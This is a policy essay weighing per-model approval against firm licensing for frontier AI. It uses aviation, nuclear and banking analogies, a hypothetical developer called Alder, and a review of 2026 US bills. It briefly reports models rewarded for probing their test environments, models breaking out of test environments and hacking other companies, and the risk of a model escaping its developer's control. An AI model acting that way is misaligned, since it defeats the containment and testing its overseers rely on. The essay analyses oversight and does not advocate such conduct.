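Ball and Ramakrishnan are right about a pill that has already shipped. A hosted AI model is more like the next batch, because the developer still controls the weights, instructions and filters each time a customer uses it. Open weights are like the shipped pill in that the maker can no longer change them, but users can copy them for free and make them more powerful, which patients can't do with a pill.

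#### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate to approve an aircraft's design and a production certificate to allow a manufacturer to build copies of it. Each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate, and an airline needs an operating certificate to carry passengers. The FAA can therefore treat a fault as a problem with the design, the factory, the individual aircraft or the airline.

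The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The case partly supports rules about products, because every aircraft of the type had the fault, whichever airline flew it, and governments removed the danger by grounding the type. But the approval had depended on Boeing's conduct. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who needed to understand the change did not. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the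 FAA officials who decided what training pilots would need. The manuals for American airlines did not mention MCAS.

The US House transportation committee's final report on the crashes, published in September 2020, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and grossly inadequate oversight by the FAA. An authority that approves AI models would be in a similar position to the FAA if it relied on the developer's own tests. It would need to know whether the developer had reported all its results, whether the model had changed since the tests, and whether employees felt free to raise problems.

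A later accident resulted from a factory error rather than the approved design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and investigators found that factory workers had refitted it without four bolts that the design included. The FAA responded by refusing to let Boeing increase MAX production and by inspecting its factories more closely, much as an AI regulator might limit a developer whose staff had left a filter switched off.

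#### Reactors and the companies that run them

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can certify a standard reactor design once for several power companies to use. To build one, a company still needs a licence for a particular site, and the people who operate the controls need personal licences. Both new reactors at the Vogtle power station in Georgia use a certified Westinghouse design under licences for that station.

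*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses nuclear, drug and aviation regulation as templates for approving AI, and notes that a reactor needs permission both to be built and to operate. An AI authority could likewise assess a base model once and then license each organization that wanted to run it. A hospital group and a hacking contractor might use the same weights under different license conditions.

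The comparison with reactors fails once people can copy a model's weights. The commission knows where every commercial reactor in the country is, but a regulator might not be able to track copies of weights sent over the internet.

#### Banks and unheeded warnings

Bank supervision comes closest to a firm licence, and its record is mixed. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw their money faster than the bank could raise cash. The Federal Reserve's review a month later found that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little about the problems they did find. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed. Critics of firm licensing consider finding bad conduct the hardest part, but inspectors had found it here and the bank still failed.

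The case also shows how hard it is to set a threshold for regulating firms. Bommasani and colleagues point out that US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, but Silicon Valley Bank fell below that threshold with about $210 billion.

Banks are also subject to rules about particular products, such as consumer protection laws for loans, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such rules complement supervision of the whole firm. The experience of these industries supports their view that regulators need to examine a developer's conduct, but it gives less support to a sharp choice between regulating products and regulating firms. Where a design can be dangerous in anyone's hands, regulators approve the design and also check the companies whose work can make an approved design unsafe.

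### One model at six moments

Alder, a hypothetical company, trains a model that turns out to be extremely good at finding flaws in software. Alder's country requires both per-model approval and a firm licence. The approval law requires permission at the three points discussed in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*: before training, before offering access through an API, and before publishing the weights. The firm licence sets conditions on security, monitoring, testing and release.

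| Moment | Can officials act through per-model approval? | Can officials act through the firm licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, but they can judge only a plan | Yes |
| Internal use | No, unless the law adds a separate approval | Yes |
| Hosted release | Yes | Yes |
| Update | Only if the update needs fresh approval | Yes |
| Theft | No | Before the theft, and afterwards over Alder's response |
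| Open release | Yes, until publication | Yes, until publication |

Before training there is no model to test, so Alder submits a safety case for its plan, and the authority decides whether it believes the company can carry the plan out. That decision is already partly a judgement about the firm. Under the licence, an inspector can return during training and check what Alder's software rewards. If it rewards the model for probing its test environment, as OpenAI's did, the inspector can tell Alder to fix that before the habit becomes stronger.

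**Internal use.** Alder finishes training and lets 400 researchers use the model to edit the company's code. The approval law doesn't apply, because no customer has access and Alder has not published the weights. A legislature could require permission for internal use, but it would have to decide whether a small safety test counts as use. If tests counted, Alder would need approval to run the test that the authority needs to judge the model. The licence avoids this problem by setting conditions for all internal work, such as live monitoring and limited internet access.

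**Hosted release.** The authority tests the model together with the filters Alder plans to use, and approves it. Two months later, Alder loosens the filters because customers complain that they block harmless questions. The weights have not changed, so if the approval covered only the weights, Alder has broken no rule. A firm licence could require Alder to retest its safeguards after any such change.

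Governments can act quickly at this stage because one company still controls access. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. The order worked faster than any formal review could have.

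**Update.** Alder trains the model further on computer code, and its hacking ability improves. If the approval law treats the updated model as new, the authority can test it again. If the law exempts minor updates, Alder makes the first decision about whether the update is minor. Under the licence, Alder must report any large gain in dangerous abilities, whatever caused it.

If an intruder copies Alder's model weights, the approval law has no further use, because the thief can run the model without seeking approval. The licence would have been most useful before the theft, when an inspector could have required better security. Afterwards, officials can require Alder to report the theft within a day, identify the version taken and help software companies find the flaws the model might exploit. They could also revoke Alder's licence, which might make other developers more careful but would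 not affect the stolen copy.

Suppose that nobody steals the model, but Alder, its developer, decides to publish the weights. Under per-model approval, the authority can refuse permission. Under firm licensing, officials can enforce a release condition in Alder's licence. If that condition requires consent for each set of weights, the licence contains per-model approval. After publication, officials can punish a breach, but they cannot get the copies back.

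While Alder controls the model, the firm licence gives officials more opportunities to act than per-model approval does, especially during internal use and after changes to a hosted service. Approval is most valuable for an irreversible decision, such as publishing the weights. A sensible combination would be a continuing licence for the firm and a separate approval before open release, run by one authority or by two that share information. The example assumes that Alder is a known company in a country with both laws, which is not true of every developer.

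### Dangerous models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier become able to help people cause great harm, rules for the largest developers will miss many of the companies that make such models. They suggest that officials might write separate rules for less advanced developers if the number of firms able to build these models were manageable, but they doubt it would stay manageable for long.

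Per-model approval has a similar gap. A capability test could in principle cover a dangerous model from a company of any size, but only if the authority can find the company and has jurisdiction over it. A developer abroad can publish weights that people download everywhere, and users can then make the model more capable. According to Goemans and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An attacker with an older model may likewise be able to make up some of the difference in capability by paying for more computing power.

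Goemans and colleagues accept that the best models still set the limit on what anyone can do with scaffolding and extra computing power. They worry that as freely available models improve, more people will be able to reach a dangerous level of capability, even if frontier models stay ahead. A country that supervises its five largest laboratories very well could still face more danger each year from models made by other developers.

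Cloud companies offer another place to intervene, since attackers who cannot afford enough chips have to rent them. Goemans and colleagues discuss three methods:

- The cloud company checks its customers' identities.
- Automatic software looks for signs of misuse in what customers do, and keeps records only when it finds something suspicious.
- The company looks for unusual patterns of computing, such as a sudden, very large search for flaws in code.

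They think the methods would work best together. A warning from the software and a jump in computing use might justify a closer look, unless the company had already confirmed that the customer was a security firm. They also list serious obstacles, including privacy law, customers who encrypt their work, and the possibility that an attack won't use enough computing power to stand out. None of these methods would help against someone who runs a small model at home.

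### Protecting the people and systems at risk

Where officials can control neither the model nor its maker, they can still make an attack less likely to succeed and easier to recover from. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They published the essay in November to announce a research organization that will work partly on resilience, so they have a stake in the subject. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, society needs protection that does not depend on every model being well behaved or on keeping models away from dangerous people.

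The protection would differ for each danger. Software companies can guard against hacking by repairing flaws faster, and hospitals can do so by keeping working copies of their records offline. Companies that make DNA to order can guard against biological weapons by checking what customers order and who they are. Goemans and colleagues point out that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen orders well. A supplier's check works whether the customer got the design from a frontier model, a two-year-old open model or a textbook.

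In some of these cases, attackers can start using a new model before defenders can. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* observes that organizations adopt new technology slowly. One person can download a model and start looking for vulnerable computers the same night, while a hospital that wants to use the same model for defence may first need a budget, a contract, a privacy review and staff who know how to use it. Publishing defensive tools is therefore not enough, and governments may have to pay for people to install them.

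Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that such work tends to be underfunded because the benefits of a more robust society are spread among many people, while the costs fall on a few organizations. He finds that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm, through tests and limits on use, and neglect how institutions would respond together if prevention failed. Drawing on nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, he proposes that institutions agree on their actions in advance, use shared procedures, and have a permanent place to coordinate.

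If someone stole Alder's model, for example, somebody would have to warn software companies, decide which hospitals and power companies needed help first, and keep details of the flaws from reaching more attackers. Without an agreed plan, Alder's lawyers might take days to decide whom they were allowed to tell.

Resilience also has limits. A software company can sometimes patch a flaw within days, but many organizations install patches late, and some old equipment cannot be patched. A new disease could spread widely before anyone had produced enough vaccine. Governments would still gain from keeping the most dangerous models closed for some months, provided that defenders used the time. A firm licence could help by requiring a developer to give hospitals, power companies and the makers of important software access to a new model's defensive abilities before models with the same abilities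 became free to download.

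## Where current laws and bills place the risk

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, but its members had proposed several. What triggers a bill's rules, what duties they impose, and what officials could stop or withdraw are better guides than its title to where its sponsors think the danger lies. A bill treats the model as the danger if it lets officials block a model, and the company if it lets them withhold the company's permission to operate.

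Many current laws and bills place the risk in both the model and the organization. They cover companies based on the models those companies develop, regulate how the companies behave, and reserve the strongest powers for stopping individual models.

| Text and status | Trigger | Main duties | What officials could stop or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, introduced 3 December | Release of an advanced model | Outside evaluation and approval before release | A model's release |
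| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft of 2 December | Use of a frontier model inside or outside the firm | Government testing, safety standards, possible limits on pace | A model's release, or a dangerous model in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version; July original sent to committee | In July, a model above 10^26 operations, with more duties for firms that spend heavily | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | A dangerous model |
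| Ban Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 | Work on "advanced" AI | A permit, and official access to facilities | A laboratory's advanced work |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October | Frontier developers and their models | Periodic outside evaluation of both | A model's release or use, through a court |
| White House review, set up in June | A new frontier model | None, since the review is voluntary | Nothing under the review itself |
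| White House auditor deadline, 31 December | Being a frontier developer | Hire an external safety auditor | No announced penalty |
| California, New York and Illinois laws, enacted | Training compute, with more duties above a revenue threshold | Safety frameworks, disclosure, incident reports | In California, nothing; the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act, enacted | A general-purpose model, with more duties if it poses "systemic risk" | Risk assessment, security, incident reports | A model's availability in the EU |

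The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but President Trump could veto them.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The bill's strongest power concerns models, although its name suggests continuous supervision of companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It calls this a licensing regime, but the bill would license models rather than companies.

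A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent organizations would evaluate the models. Like any approval at release, the system would miss incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, but it would give officials a say before a developer published a model's weights.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and, as Targeted News Service reported, a draft text on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, and Hashim and colleagues say the act is the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties. When they announced the outline, Jacobs criticized companies for writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies, an apparent reference to the July attack. The act would include civil penalties and an emergency power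 to stop dangerous models, according to the statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. This is per-model approval in many respects, but it starts earlier than MONITOR's and lets officials see how a company works. Government evaluators could run the tests, so the developer would not need permission for them, but someone would still have to contain the model.

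Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI without waiting for a regulator to act.

The most unusual part of the draft would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

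A limit on capability growth is a rule about a company, even though officials would have to test models to enforce it. Suppose the length of task a company's best model can complete may no more than double every six months. Within six months, a company whose best model handles five-hour tasks could build one that handles eight-hour tasks, but a company whose best model handles only two-hour tasks could not build an identical one.

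Such a limit would be hard to measure. CAISI would have to decide whether a better score from new settings alone, like GPT-5.6 Sol's on ARC-AGI-3, counted as growth. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check but would not cover gains from new settings.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by less than a year, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of today's best models before most of the rules begin.

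### Whether approval would end open-weight release

One objection to requiring approval before release is that it would end open-weight models. A regulator might approve a hosted model because the developer keeps control of it, but a developer that publishes the weights gives up that control. If the standard required safeguards to keep working after release, perhaps no capable open-weight model could meet it.

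Losing these models would also hurt defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used one to investigate the July break-in. Since American rules would not bind Chinese companies, the main effect might be to leave the open release of models to foreign developers.

But an approval requirement need only block the models that fail, and which ones fail depends on the standard. An authority could retrain each model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and approve any that would add little to the existing danger. Many models some way behind the frontier would probably pass. The objection is much stronger for frontier models, because a strict authority might always withhold approval until other developers had released something similar.

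Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer did not address the objection when they announced their outline, though Beyer invited further comments on the legislation.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists as pending before House committees. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

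Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three. It relies on independent organizations to verify safety and sets no binding federal safety standards, although the government could still block a dangerous model.

The July version defines "frontier model" but mostly regulates companies. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later substantial modification. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to modify it substantially, the total would pass the threshold. Anyone who had trained or started to train such a model would be a frontier developer.

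The bill then sorts these developers by size. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a "large" one has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. That averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law. The bill also counts affiliates' spending, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a company. Even without that rule, five companies that each spent $400 million a year would all pass $1 billion within three years.

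*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the announcement from Obernolte's office, includes praise for sparing smaller innovators by tying coverage to heavy investment in AI research. That praise fits the bill's heavier duties better than its basic ones. A small company with one model above the compute threshold would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, and a company that spent billions without training such a model would fall outside the bill. The bill's trigger is close to the mixed one that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible first step.

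Large developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework. For the very largest developers, an organization licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether the framework was good enough. If a framework allowed staff five days to respond to a security alert, and they always responded in four, the company would pass the audit, but the licensed organization could still conclude that five days was far too long.

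*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill, combines the two views in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers the risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. "Storage" is relevant to theft, and "use" to internal deployment. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of several listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

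That wording covers some dangers poorly. It would be hard to apply to the theft of an unused training method, because the developer's own models would have played no part. The single-incident rule could also exclude many smaller attacks. A thousand unrelated break-ins that cost $5 million each would do $5 billion in damage, but none would reach the threshold.

### The Ban Superintelligence Act

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting it with him. Although the title refers to a kind of AI system, the bill comes closest of these proposals to licensing firms.

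*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a proposal under which laboratories would need a permit to work on "advanced" AI. They would have to give a new department complete access to their computer systems and buildings, including data centres. The department would decide what counted as advanced and could change the threshold as the technology improved. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years, which would prevent them from avoiding the consequences by moving to another company.

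The ban itself places the risk in the model, since it would bar even a careful developer from building a superintelligent system. A summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines such a system as one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

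The first part of that definition is very broad. Existing models match skilled people at many kinds of work, so a court would have to decide which people and tasks to use for comparison. A strict reading might outlaw models that millions of people use today.

The sponsors' reasons are more about companies. In a separate statement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would pause or halt development if they could not make it safe, and accuses them of racing ahead anyway. The bill would pause advanced development until the new regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A laboratory with a permit might therefore still need its models reviewed.

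### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let officials block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to convince a federal court.

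Independent evaluators would periodically examine both the companies and their models. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk of a listed kind (*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The draft therefore recognises that a company's conduct matters, but it only allows models to be stopped. A court might well have found that the eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters posed too uncertain a danger to count as an imminent risk, even though the lapse was good evidence of poor supervision.

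Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Under the draft, the court would give no special weight to the views of the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

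Critics also disliked that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The July version of FRONTIER addresses this by requiring a licence for organizations that evaluate the largest developers.

Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and the company would revise it. He also suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim credited the company with good provisions on security and with addressing containment failures and automated AI research.

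There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because officials could otherwise use a safety power to punish a company they dislike. But waiting for a court could be disastrous with open weights, because a developer might publish them before the court rules. The delay matters less for a hosted model, which the court can still order the company to withdraw after a hearing. A short automatic pause, followed by a prompt hearing, would protect the public without giving officials the final word.

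### The White House's review and auditor deadline

Around the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews in which federal agencies assess new frontier models, mainly for their hacking ability.

The review is voluntary in law, but developers may have less choice in practice. The White House used existing export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* calls these restrictions ad hoc and blames the lack of a clear legal framework. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company planning a major release would take a considerable risk by declining a review, because the government has other ways to restrict its model.

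The auditor deadline applies to companies. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues mention no law behind the deadline and no penalty for missing it. Several of the bills would legally require outside evaluations, which suggests that federal law does not yet require them. The deadline is best understood as political pressure, though companies that saw what happened to Fable 5 may take it seriously.

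A developer could also meet the deadline by signing a contract, without completing an audit. Bullock's worry about lenient auditors applies here too, unless the task force specifies which auditors are qualified and what they must examine.

### Laws already in force or enacted

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to companies based on features of both the model and the firm, and they regulate the companies' conduct. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer, with more duties, if its annual revenue is also above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws it compares use revenue only for this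 second category. The European Union's AI Act first classifies the model, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But the duties fall on the model's provider, which must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

Federal legislation could remove some of the state duties. The July version of FRONTIER, Anthropic's draft and a Senate proposal would each override parts of the state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate proposal, which combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. MONITOR, SAFE AI and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer whose model had federal approval could still face penalties in California for failing to follow its own safety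 framework.
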